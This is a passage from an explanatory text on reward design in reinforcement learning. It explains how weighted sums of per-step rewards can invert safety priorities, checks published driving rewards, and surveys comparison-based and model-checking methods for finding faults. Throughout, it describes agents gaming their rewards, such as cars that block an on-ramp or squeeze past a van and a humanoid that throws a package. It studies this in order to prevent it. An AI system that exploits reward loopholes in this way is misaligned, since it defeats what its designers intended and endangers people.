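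10 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 6 × b = 10 + 6b

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns b at every step, or 22b in the same time. Staying earns more when 22b > 10 + 6b, or b > 0.625.

With b = 0.7, the states are in the right order (1 > 0.7 > 0), but over 22 steps the intended cycle earns 14.2 and staying at the water earns 15.4. In a run of 200 steps, an agent that follows the intended cycle is fed for about 90 steps, and one that stays at the water is never fed. As with the car behind the van, the result depends on how often each reward comes. The agent can collect the smaller reward at every step but the larger one on only 10 steps in 22.

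The limit on b depends on the distance. If food and water are L steps apart, the same calculation gives b > 10/(10 + L). Thirst in the real task is less predictable, since it can set in on the way to the food and send the agent back with nothing eaten. Let q = 0.9^L be the chance of reaching the food before thirst sets in. On average the agent has 10 steps before it is thirsty again, and it spends 10q of them eating and 10(1 − q) walking. It then needs another 10(1 − q) steps to get back. Staying at the water is better when

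b[10 + 10(1 − q)] > 10q + 10(1 − q)b

and this simplifies to b > q. The table gives both limits for the shortest and longest distances on the two grids, and for the 6 steps of the example.

| Steps between food and water | Limit on b, thirst after exactly 10 steps of eating | Limit on b, random thirst |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (4 by 4 grid, shortest) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 5 (6 by 6 grid, shortest) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
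| 6 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 9 (4 by 4 grid, longest) | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 16 (6 by 6 grid, longest) | 0.38 | 0.19 |

When thirst is random, a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty does no harm at the shortest distance on either grid but causes failure at the longest. This is consistent with the results of the participant whose function gave 0.5 and failed only in the harder layouts. It probably also explains many of the 11 functions that passed in adjacent corners and failed in opposite ones.

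Punishing the worst state more severely, which many designers would try next, makes the problem worse. If being hungry and thirsty earns −1 instead of 0, the limit falls to q − (1 − q), because the agent is now penalized at every step of the walk back to the water. At 9 steps the limit is −0.23, so the agent stays at the water even if it is penalized slightly for standing there. One participant noticed this effect and decided that the penalty was too large because the agent would incur it on the way back.

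### What watching a trained agent can miss

The participants could watch their agents, and so can the designers of driving rewards. If a car drives badly in every run, for example by circling to collect progress, the designer will notice and change the reward. But Knox and colleagues point out that a subtle loophole, which limits performance without dominating it, is harder to find by watching.

An order break may also occur only in a rare situation. Suppose that in one drive out of 200 a van blocks the street for long enough to make squeezing past worthwhile. A designer who watches 50 drives has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no such case, and would need to watch about 600 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general pattern, in which designers make sure that the reward works in the scenarios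 they think of, and the agent then meets others. The participants whose functions worked only with food and water close together fit this pattern well. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the scenarios the designer had in mind.

Designers can miss failures even when they test the hardest-looking scenarios first. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that picks the next environment in which a designer should check a driving reward. With simulated designers, it led to better rewards than picking environments at random or by apparent difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other vehicles.

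The length of training also matters. Designers are strongly tempted to shorten the trial runs when each one takes 12 to 72 hours, as it can in the simulations of human movement in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025). Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a final reward. In that case, the designer has approved the behaviour of a partly trained car but will release a fully trained one. If the car needs many attempts to discover that squeezing past the van earns more reward, it may discover this only in the last, long training run, after the weights are fixed.

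Even with enough training time, a learner may be too weak to find the behaviour the reward favours. Better steering makes collisions less likely, so the collision penalty counts for less in the decision to pass. A clumsy car may therefore wait behind the van when a more skilful one with the same weights would squeeze past. A designer who has watched only the clumsy car will think that it puts safety first.

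A designer may also make the reverse mistake and change weights that were correct, when the car drove badly because the learner failed. One way to check is to compute the return of the bad run. A high return would suggest that the reward is at fault. Published papers seldom make this check easy. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving papers whose rewards included *shaping*, meaning extra terms that encourage certain ways of driving instead of measuring how well the drive went. Only three reported the returns of their trained cars.

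Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. A designer may tune shaping terms this way, provided they stay separate from the reward that defines the task, because shaping is part of the method for solving the problem, and engineers may adjust a method until it works. A designer may also watch a trained car and realise that the task was poorly understood, for instance that nobody had considered how close the car should come to cyclists. The designer may then change the reward, but only to match the new understanding. Knox and colleagues object to changing the definition of a good drive because another definition is easier for a particular learner. When a single weighted sum mixes shaping terms with terms that define the task, it is hard to know which of these changes a designer is making.

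### Language models in the designer's place

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to automate much of the loop. In Eureka, an early example, a language model writes several reward functions as code, a learner trains on each, and the model revises the most successful one using statistics from training. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compares such systems under comparable conditions. It introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that includes versions of 14 published methods. The main comparison covers six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Most methods ran for five rounds of eight candidate rewards, so one search trained 40 policies.

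Much like human designers, the automated ones mostly write rewards as weighted sums, and in later rounds they mainly tune the coefficients without changing the structure. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives this as the likely reason that each extra round helps less. In a separate test, Eureka could write 16 candidate rewards all at once or one after another, revising each time. The choice made little difference to the best result on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 at once did worst, so feedback helps when the first attempts have not already solved the task.

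The revisions also do not bring the rewards closer to the ones that experts wrote for the same tasks. The benchmark includes a measure of distance between two reward functions that ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. Across 40 combinations of method and task in one group of robot-arm tasks, the distance to the expert reward fell significantly between the first round and the last in 1 case and rose in 10, yet the trained robots still improved. This is what one would expect if the later rounds were adapting the reward to the learner, but it does not prove the kind of overfitting that Booth and colleagues describe, because the expert rewards have faults of their own.

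In one simulated task, a robot arm had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The expert-written reward combined distance to the itch, speed, contact force and other terms. The trained policy did well on this reward, scoring at least 75 per cent of what counts as full marks, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It did poorly on a second reward, which the simulator's makers had designed to reflect human preferences. If the patient's safety ranks above the scratching, this is an order break in the expert-written reward.

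Two of the benchmark's authors rated 257 video clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced them. For simple tabletop tasks, their judgements of whether the robot had done its job agreed well with the measured score (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.78). For the tasks with patients, the correlation was only 0.36. From the camera's distance, the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient, let alone how hard, and they tended to rate these clips higher than their measured scores. The panel was very small, both raters had helped write the paper, and they agreed only moderately on whether a movement looked natural (0.54). But force is hard to see on video whatever the size of the panel, and a designer who judges a car's braking from a rendering of the intersection faces the same difficulty.

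Watching does help with visible faults. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid to stand behind a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka, which receives only numbers as feedback, arrived at a reward under which the humanoid threw the package, and the numbers looked fine because the package reached the target. Lee and colleagues added a model that identifies from videos of the trained policy which parts of the instruction it violated, and the resulting reward produced a push. Their rewards are still weighted sums, with one term for each part of the instruction, and the system can respond to a fault by revising the weights. In the October comparison, the same method was less consistent on the humanoid and patient tasks, possibly because success there is hard to judge by eye.

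### A task on which the weights hardly mattered

Some rewards are less sensitive to their weights than the evidence so far might suggest. Selder and colleagues trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, using a reward with three weighted terms: a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for distance from the target and a penalty for effort. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100 per cent, although the largest ones slowed learning. Changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 also made hardly any difference. They conclude that a wide range of weights will work if designers follow some basic principles.

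This is good evidence that setting weights by trial and error can be easy, and the study is larger than most. The result is probably due to the choice of reward terms. The distance penalty and the completion bonus both favour getting the finger to the button, so their relative weights matter little. The effort penalty conflicts with both, because staying still takes the least effort, and here the weights mattered a good deal. With effort weights above 10, the arm could not do the task under three of the four effort measures, and in some cases it did not move at all.

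In another task, the finger had to follow a moving target, and the arm could earn the bonus at every step instead of once per attempt. A bonus weight of 8, which had worked well for the buttons, made the tracking less accurate, and weights of 1 or less did better. Selder and colleagues suspect that the repeated bonus added up to too much.

Selder and colleagues also kept the sign of each term fixed and changed only its size, while many of Booth and colleagues' 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty rewarded states that others penalised. This may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. For a driving reward, it matters more that safety and progress often conflict, as effort and movement do. Selder and colleagues did not test penalties for failure, such as one for a fall, and the priority of safety usually depends on these terms.

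## Checking the order by comparing example drives

A designer can find some order breaks by hand, without training an agent. The designer writes down two drives that everyone would rank the same way, adds up the rewards for each, and checks whether the better drive has the higher return. Knox gives a five-step example in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. One car makes progress for four steps, earning 1 each time, and crashes on the fifth for a penalty of 1, so its return is 3. A car that never moves gets 0. The reward function therefore ranks the drive that ends in a crash above staying put.

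The method relies on people being better at ranking drives than at scoring them. Most designers can immediately say whether a smooth but slow drive is better than a crash, though few could say how many points it deserves.

### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published driving rewards. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, and assumed that everyone with a stake would choose the parked car. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten papers they studied most closely; in the tenth, a collision seemed to be impossible. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher return than staying parked.

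One of the seven comes from a 2019 paper by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, in which a car learns to drive through a roundabout in the CARLA simulator. Every tenth of a second, the car earns its speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 5, and loses 0.1 for the time taken. A collision subtracts 10 and leaving the lane subtracts 1. The time limit is 50 seconds, or 500 steps. Knox and colleagues assume a route of 125 metres, a constant 5 metres per second and no penalty for steering. The car then reaches the halfway point after 12.5 seconds, or 125 steps, where it leaves its lane and crashes:

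G(crash) = 125 × 5 − 125 × 0.1 − 10 − 1 = 601.5

G(idle) = −500 × 0.1 = −50

The collision penalty equals the speed reward for two steps, or a fifth of a second. It would have to exceed 661.5 for the parked car to earn a higher total reward than the car that crashes.

The assumptions hardly affect the ranking. A car that left its lane and crashed as soon as it set off would get −11, which is still better than −50. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, but including it doesn't change the ranking either. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, applied every 0.4 seconds, the two returns are about 520 and −29.

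The table gives their estimates for six of the nine reward functions. CIRL is another system trained in CARLA, and LeTS-Drive steers a car through crowds of pedestrians.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, city driving | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
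| Isele and colleagues, intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | About −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the appendix prints −515.71, but the reward function gives about −2,342, and the rest of the published calculation agrees with that figure.)

In the original CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues record it, total collision damage subtracts 0.00002, which the car recovers by driving 0.02 millimetres. CIRL's penalties are much larger, but its speed reward can still outweigh them. In the imagined crash, the car loses 100 for hitting a vehicle and 1,000 for spending one second in the oncoming lane. CIRL also rewards speed in kilometres per hour at every step, so 300 steps at 60 km/h earn 18,000.

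All seven reward functions that failed the test give the car a positive reward at every step of ordinary driving, mostly for speed or distance. The two that passed, those of Isele and colleagues and LeTS-Drive, instead subtract a little at each step, and their collision penalties are larger than the total penalty for waiting until time runs out. The difference again comes from how reward adds up over many steps, even in functions that researchers had tuned until they were satisfied with the driving.

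All nine functions give their highest return to the completed drive, so even a function that fails the test gives a car that is sure of arriving no reason to prefer a crash. The wrong ranking matters when the car might not arrive.

### The crash rate at which driving stops paying

A reward function can rank the three outcomes correctly and still encourage reckless driving. In another example from Knox's slides, a completed drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that completes 90 per cent of its drives and crashes on the rest has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the return for staying parked, although most people would not want such a car on the road.

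To find out how much risk a reward function allows, Knox and colleagues calculate its *indifference point*. This is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

Suppose the returns are 0 for the parked car, 100 for a completed drive and −50 for a crash. Then p = 50/150 = 1/3. Driving has the higher expected return as soon as the car completes more than a third of its trips, even if it crashes on all the others.

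A distance between crashes is easier to judge than a probability. For every crash, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips, and it also covers half a trip before the crash itself. The distance per crash is therefore

[p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length

With p = 1/3, the car completes an average of half a trip for every crash. It also drives half a trip before each crash, so it averages one trip length between crashes. If the trip is a kilometre long, this reward function favours driving over parking for any car that averages more than a kilometre between crashes.

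For the intersection reward of Isele and colleagues, p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. At that value, the car completes roughly five turns per crash. Each turn is about 20 metres long, so the car needs to cover only 110 metres between crashes. For LeTS-Drive, p is 0.96 and the distance is about one kilometre. The seven other functions have no indifference point, because even a drive that is certain to crash gets a higher return than parking.

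Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions among American drivers and with a rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, which they made by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the figure for that age group. None of the nine reward functions required driving as safe as the drunk teenager's. The strictest, LeTS-Drive, would favour driving even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager, which puts their estimate for the teenager at about 2,000 kilometres per crash.

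They describe the human figures as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts, since the law lets 16-year-olds drive but not drunk people. One of the seven functions that preferred the crash was written for a racing video game, and they say nobody should judge it by real-road standards. The comparison may also be unfair because the human figures cover all kinds of driving, while the two functions with an indifference point are for a 20-metre turn and a 40-metre stretch among pedestrians, where crashes are presumably more frequent per kilometre. This could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of 2,000.

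The same formula shows how large a penalty would have to be. The number of completed trips per crash at the indifference point is

p/(1 − p) = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(idle)]

A standard of 2,000 kilometres per crash allows one crash per 100,000 turns of 20 metres each. In the reward of Isele and colleagues, G(success) − G(idle) is 1.8, so the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to meet this standard. This calculation does not show whether a car could still learn to drive under such a penalty.

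### Drives that nobody writes down

These calculations cover only the drives that the designer thinks of. The car stuck behind the delivery van earns 1 for each step of movement and loses 20 for squeezing past. With a collision penalty of 1,000, a crash halfway through a trip with 600 steps of movement returns 300 − 1,000 = −700, so the function correctly ranks a parked car, which returns 0, above the crash. But if the van stays for 30 steps, squeezing past without a collision returns 30 − 20 = 10 more than waiting. A designer who compares only the crash and the parked car would miss this, because neither involves a near miss.

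Knox and colleagues suggest a way to find more pairs of drives to compare once a trained car has done something undesirable. The designer takes the recorded drive, changes it just enough to remove the undesirable part, and calculates the return of each version. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour. This helps only with faults someone has already noticed. A model checker can search exhaustively for bad runs, but it needs a formal model of the road.

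Several newer methods use many comparisons instead of one or two. They differ mainly in where the runs come from and who or what ranks them.

### Ranking successes above failures

In many robot tasks, a program can detect whether the robot has succeeded, so it can rank runs without human help. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, use this to avoid wasted training. In their system, CARD, a language model writes a reward function as code. The first version goes straight to training, because there are no runs to compare yet. For each revision, CARD recalculates the rewards for the recorded runs and checks whether the successful ones score higher than the failures. If this ranking's accuracy is above 0.8, training goes ahead. Otherwise the language model receives the share of runs in the right order, along with the details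 of two of them, and writes another revision.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, with two rounds of revision. It roughly matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 tasks, and was clearly better on 3. It used about 14,000 tokens of language-model input and output per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Most of that saving comes from querying the model 3 times instead of 96, rather than from the ranking check. When they removed individual kinds of feedback on three of the tasks, including feedback from the ranking check, performance sometimes dropped considerably.

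CARD's check has a serious weakness as a test for order breaks, because it compares the average reward per step instead of the return. Sun and colleagues chose the average because a successful run usually ends early, and a long failed run can collect more reward simply by lasting longer. But the learner maximises the return, so the extra reward that the check ignores can lead the learner to prefer a failed run. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 steps with an average reward of 1, while a failed run lasts 100 steps with an average of 0.5. The check compares 1 with 0.5 and passes the reward function, but the returns are 20 and 50, so the learner would earn more from the failed run.

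A threshold of 0.8 is also too lenient for a safety priority. It may be sensible for deciding whether a revision deserves a training run, but a designer who puts safety first would want to know about every wrong ranking.

### Scoring the weights on many pairs

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, summarise the comparisons in a single score. A person watches pairs of runs and says which is better in each. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the returns agree with these choices. Let P be the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree and Q the number on which they disagree. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

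(P − Q) / (P + Q)

With 12 pairs right and 3 wrong, it is 9/15 = 0.6. (The full formula, which allows for ties, is a version of the Kendall rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used.)

To test whether the coefficient helps designers, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights in Lunar Lander, a standard task of landing a spacecraft between two flags. An expert, one of the paper's authors, had judged 148 pairs of video clips. The participants saw 15 of these pairs and tried to find weights that matched the expert's preferences. Five participants saw the returns for both runs in each pair, so they could check the rankings one at a time. The other six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

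No one trained an agent while the participants were tuning the weights. Afterwards, Muslimani and colleagues trained five agents on each participant's final reward function. Agents trained on weights from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. Participants who saw the coefficient also rated the work as 30 per cent less demanding, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't.

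The difference in landings is large and statistically significant, but the groups were tiny, and the standard errors of the two averages were 18 and 20 percentage points. A larger study could find a much smaller effect. Seeing every wrong ranking on the screen was apparently not enough to help the group without the coefficient, which did badly, perhaps because a change that corrects one pair can easily put another in the wrong order.

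The coefficient counts every pair equally, which is a drawback for a designer who cares about priorities. A reward function that ranks 14 of 15 pairs correctly scores 0.87, whether the pair it gets wrong shows two nearly identical landings or a crash and a parked car. The designer would have to check the safety pairs separately and require that all of them be ranked correctly.

Because tuning by hand remained laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the reward function from the comparisons. The coefficient is hard to use for this because it changes only when a pair switches order, so they replaced it with Soft-TAC, which changes smoothly with the difference between the two returns. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC matched or beat the usual way of learning rewards from preferences, and in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 it led to more distinct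 driving styles. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with error-free judgements and in the limit where Soft-TAC becomes the coefficient itself, the best-scoring reward functions are exactly those that rank all the judged pairs correctly. Two such functions therefore get the same score, even if one contains an order break in a situation outside the judged pairs.

### Narrowing the weights with questions

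Since many sets of weights can agree with the same comparisons, a designer can also keep track of all of them. Let c be the number of metres that make up for one unsafe step. Between the patient and the prompt drive at the left turn, the preference flipped at c = 20, so a designer who prefers the patient drive rules out values below 20. If the designer is also sure that c is less than 100, a good next question is whether 60 extra metres would make up for one more unsafe step. If the answer is yes, c is between 20 and 60, and if it is no, c is between 60 and 100. Each question halves the range, so ten of them reduce it from 80 metres to less than 0.1.

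Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, generalise this to any number of weights. Suppose a drive has totals x₁ to xₙ on the n objectives and the weights are w₁ to wₙ. A preference for drive A over drive B means that

w₁(x₁ᴬ − x₁ᴮ) + … + wₙ(xₙᴬ − xₙᴮ) ≥ 0

Each answer cuts the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and discards one side. The method then picks a question whose boundary passes near the centre of what remains, so that either answer removes a large part of it. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of weights and κ increases with the precision required. Ten times the precision therefore adds a fixed number of questions per weight.

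Shi and Knox invent the pair of drives instead of picking it from recordings, so that they can ask the most useful question. They compare this to asking "would you rather" questions. An invented pair may be hard to imagine or may describe drives that no car could make, so they let the program round the numbers or move the pair closer to realistic cases.

They also point out that the answers never conflict, because some possible weights remain whichever way the designer answers. This means the method cannot detect a mistake. One wrong answer from a tired designer rules out the correct weights, and no later contradiction will reveal the error. A different problem arises if the designer would not accept an unsafe step for any number of metres. This designer would answer no every time, and the range for c would narrow towards its initial upper limit. The final weight would then reflect that limit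 rather than the designer's priority.

Shi and Knox report no experiment or user study. They bound the number of questions for someone who answers every one correctly, but people comparing made-up drives may do much worse.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

The remaining source of runs is the trained policy itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward function that a designer has written and add a learned correction to it:

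new reward = written reward + correction

The correction starts at zero. A program trains a policy on the current reward and collects some of its runs, along with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drives. A judge compares runs from the two policies, the program updates the correction to fit the judgements, and the cycle repeats. If the policy has found a way to collect reward through bad behaviour, that behaviour appears in the comparisons whether or not anyone anticipated it.

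The correction could fix a wrong ranking by raising the reward for the better run or lowering it for the worse one. The method favours lowering it and leaves the written reward mostly unchanged where the rankings are already right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reason that most faulty rewards are too generous, often because designers misjudge how small rewards add up.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks: choosing pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient, watering tomatoes in a small grid world, and controlling self-driving cars that have to merge onto a highway with human traffic. In the highway task, the true objective is a short average commute, but the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Under this reward, the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp, which keeps the highway fast and stops everyone else from joining it.

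Each round used 361 comparisons for the highway and tomato tasks, 1,521 for the insulin task and 6,241 for the pandemic task. After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to better policies than all the competing methods on three tasks and matched the best competitor on the highway task. The method still matched or beat every competitor on all four tasks at the end. It worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, which suggests that the reference runs mainly need to be different rather than good.

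These results come from only three training runs per method, and the program, rather than people, generated the judgements from the true reward function, with some random error. Comparing 19 runs from one policy with 19 from another produces 361 pairs, which would be tedious for a person to judge in every round. The method is also less transparent than a weighted sum. The correction is a neural network, so the designer can no longer read off how many metres make up for an unsafe step.

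Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards, for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. The new policies stayed as good or improved in the highway and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. There, the policies had probably reached behaviour that earlier policies never did, so no comparison had corrected the reward for it.

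## How a verification query tests a reward function

Comparing example drives tests a reward function only on drives that somebody has written down or recorded. A *model checker* is a program that can search all the possible drives in a simplified description of the road, including those nobody thought of. The designer describes the car, the traffic and the reward in a formal model, then gives the program a *verification query*, which is a precise question about that model. If a drive violates the property in the query, the program can return it as a *counterexample*.

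### Searching every run of a model

A formal model consists of states and transitions between them. Vaandrager explains the search with a puzzle in *A First Introduction to Uppaal*. Six girls each know a secret, and whenever two of them talk on the phone, they share all the secrets they know. The puzzle is to find the fewest calls needed for everyone to know all six secrets. A state records who knows which secret, and each call is a transition to a new state or back to the same one. With three girls, the calls can lead to only 11 states, and three calls are enough.

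The program starts from the initial state, follows every transition, and continues from each new state until it finds no new ones. For six girls, most people soon find a solution with nine calls. The model checker UPPAAL takes a few minutes to find one with eight.

The number of states limits the method. In the puzzle, it grows roughly as 2 to the power n² for n girls, and even with special techniques UPPAAL can handle only seven girls. Driving adds another difficulty because time, position and speed vary continuously. UPPAAL groups the infinitely many possible times into a finite number of ranges, and Gu represents the other quantities as integers, for example 2.12 as 21,200.

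To check a reward function, the model also has to store the running total for each objective. A car that reaches the stop line with 40 points is then in a different state from one that reaches it with 60. Longer runs make the search harder as well. In an earlier version of Gu's system, the time for a similar exhaustive search grew exponentially with the maximum length of a run. This is a problem because accumulated reward is most likely to overturn the priority order in long runs.

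The search also covers only runs of the model, not every drive that could happen on a real road. The other vehicles in Gu's scenarios usually follow predefined routes. If cyclists never swerve in the model, the search will not find a drive in which one does.

### Reading a query aloud

UPPAAL's queries combine a letter with a symbol. A means "on all runs" and E means "on some run". Square brackets mean "in every state" and a diamond means "in at least one state". UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* gives the combinations the following meanings, where p is any condition that is true or false in a state.

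| Query | Read aloud | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `A[] p` | In every reachable state, p holds | The car never collides, whatever happens |
| `E[] p` | On some run, p holds all the way through | The car can avoid a collision |
| `E<> p` | Some run reaches a state where p holds | The car can reach the goal |

A single reachable state in which p is false disproves `A[] p`. The counterexample is the sequence of transitions that leads there, and a designer can replay it step by step in UPPAAL's simulator. To prove `A[] p`, UPPAAL has to search the whole state space. One reachable state in which p is true proves `E<> p`, but disproving it requires a complete search.

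Before any training, Gu uses an `E[]` query to check that the car can stay on the road without a collision. A car that never moves may satisfy this query, so another one adds the goal. As printed, the second query uses `E<>` and requires no collision, not off the road, and at the goal. Read literally, it checks only the final state, so a car that hit something on the way to the goal could satisfy it. The query works as intended if the collision function remembers earlier collisions, which Gu's description suggests.

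### Exhaustive search and random sampling

UPPAAL can also answer a query by simulating many random runs and counting how often something happens. *Statistical Model Checking for Priced Timed Automata* (2012) describes this method as a trade-off between testing and formal verification. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* explains that the answer is an estimated probability with a confidence interval, so it is not a proof.

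Random runs can miss a rare violation, and so can a designer who watches a few dozen drives. An exhaustive search will find even a rare violation if it finishes.

The probability also depends on the simulator, which, according to UPPAAL's documentation, draws waiting times at random and then picks among the available transitions with equal probability. The estimate therefore describes a car that acts at random, not a trained one. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, so a loophole that occurs in one of 1,000 random runs may occur in nearly every run after training. An exhaustive query is therefore the better test of a reward function that nobody has trained on yet.

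Sampling is still useful for checking the model. Gu uses it to estimate how often the car's stored reading of a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, differs from the continuous value by more than a tolerance. If the readings are often wrong, an exhaustive proof based on them may not hold for the car's actual movement.

### Checking the reward or the trained car

Many researchers who combine formal verification with reinforcement learning check the trained policy, not the reward. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in unsafe zones. They ran it 5,000 times and used the results to build a model with transition probabilities. They then used the model checker PRISM to calculate how often the vehicle would succeed in this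 model.

| | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collides | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met its requirements in both the model checker and the random tests, but it failed two of them when it started near the obstacle. The first two results matched because the model was built from 5,000 ordinary trials and therefore averaged over easy and hard starts, as the random tests did.

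Other methods examine the policy's neural network directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction in Autonomous Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Pore, Corsi et al., 2021) checks whether a simulated surgical robot could choose a movement that would take it out of its safe workspace. The program divides the possible inputs into smaller and smaller ranges until it can prove or disprove, for each range, that the robot stays inside the workspace. It then reports the share of inputs that violate this property. Because exact checks of this kind are slow, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari et al., 2023) estimates violations by sampling during training and formally verifies only the finished policies.

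Checking a policy covers only one trained network, and if the policy fails, the designer does not know whether the reward favoured the bad behaviour or the learner simply learned badly. A check on the reward needs no training, and its result applies to every learner that later trains on that reward. But it cannot show that any learner will find the behaviour the reward favours, so a designer has reason to do both checks.

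A verification query can catch a sign error like the one in the delivery vehicle's published reward. Imrie and colleagues define the reward as progress minus a cost and set the cost of a collision at −10, so the printed formula adds 10 points when the vehicle hits the obstacle. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the vehicle seldom crashed. If the same error were in working code, a query that checks whether every collision lowers the total would expose it with one short counterexample.

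Queries can also contain errors. Imrie and colleagues define code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but swap the two codes in their printed properties. As written, the first property requires the vehicle to collide in at least 60 per cent of runs.

### A reward automaton with four states

Gu makes the reward easier to check by writing it as a small state machine, the *reward automaton*. It runs alongside the model of the car and keeps a separate total for safety, comfort and progress. Its current state determines how fast each total rises or falls. The last column of the table combines the three rates with weights of 10 for safety, 1 for comfort and 5 for progress. Gu's separate reward function uses these weights before the car arrives.

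| State | Situation | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Normal driving | +1 | +1 | +1 | +16 |
| S2 | Accelerating or turning too hard | +1 | −1 | +1 | +14 |
| S3 | Not getting nearer the goal | +1 | +1 | −1 | +6 |
| S4 | Too close to an obstacle | −1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The priority order determines which state applies when several things go wrong at once. A car that is too close to an obstacle is in S4, whatever else it is doing. A car at a safe distance that is moving away from its goal is in S3, even if it is also braking hard. Its comfort total still rises in S3, so the car isn't penalized for a rough ride while it is failing to make progress.

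Gu compares the automaton to *reward machines*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues described in 2022. A reward machine is also a state machine that selects which reward applies, but it is usually used to make the reward depend on past events. For example, it can reward a robot for delivering coffee only after the robot has fetched some. Gu's four states don't depend on past events, because the car's present distance, progress and acceleration determine which one applies. The design leaves room for more context, and Gu suggests using different rewards in different weather.

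The automaton in the diagram effectively gives each moment one of four rewards instead of a sum of weighted scores, but these rewards still add up over the whole run.

### Queries about the right state

Of Gu's four example queries for the automaton, three (Q_e, Q_f and Q_g) test whether it enters the right penalty state. These three have the form `A[] condition imply state`, which is false only if the condition can hold while the automaton is in a different state.

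Q_e requires the automaton to be in state S4 whenever the car is not safe. The car is safe if its distance from an obstacle is more than S times the collision distance, where S is a whole number the designer picks and is unrelated to the state names. A counterexample would be a run in which the car comes too close to an obstacle while the safety total keeps rising.

Such a counterexample can also arise because UPPAAL evaluates the condition after every complete transition, even if no time passes before the next one. If the model updates the car's distance in one transition and moves the automaton in another, then in the state between them the car is too close but the automaton has not yet moved. Q_e would then fail even though the reward is never wrong for any length of time. The designer would have to make both changes in the same transition or exclude the intermediate state from the query.

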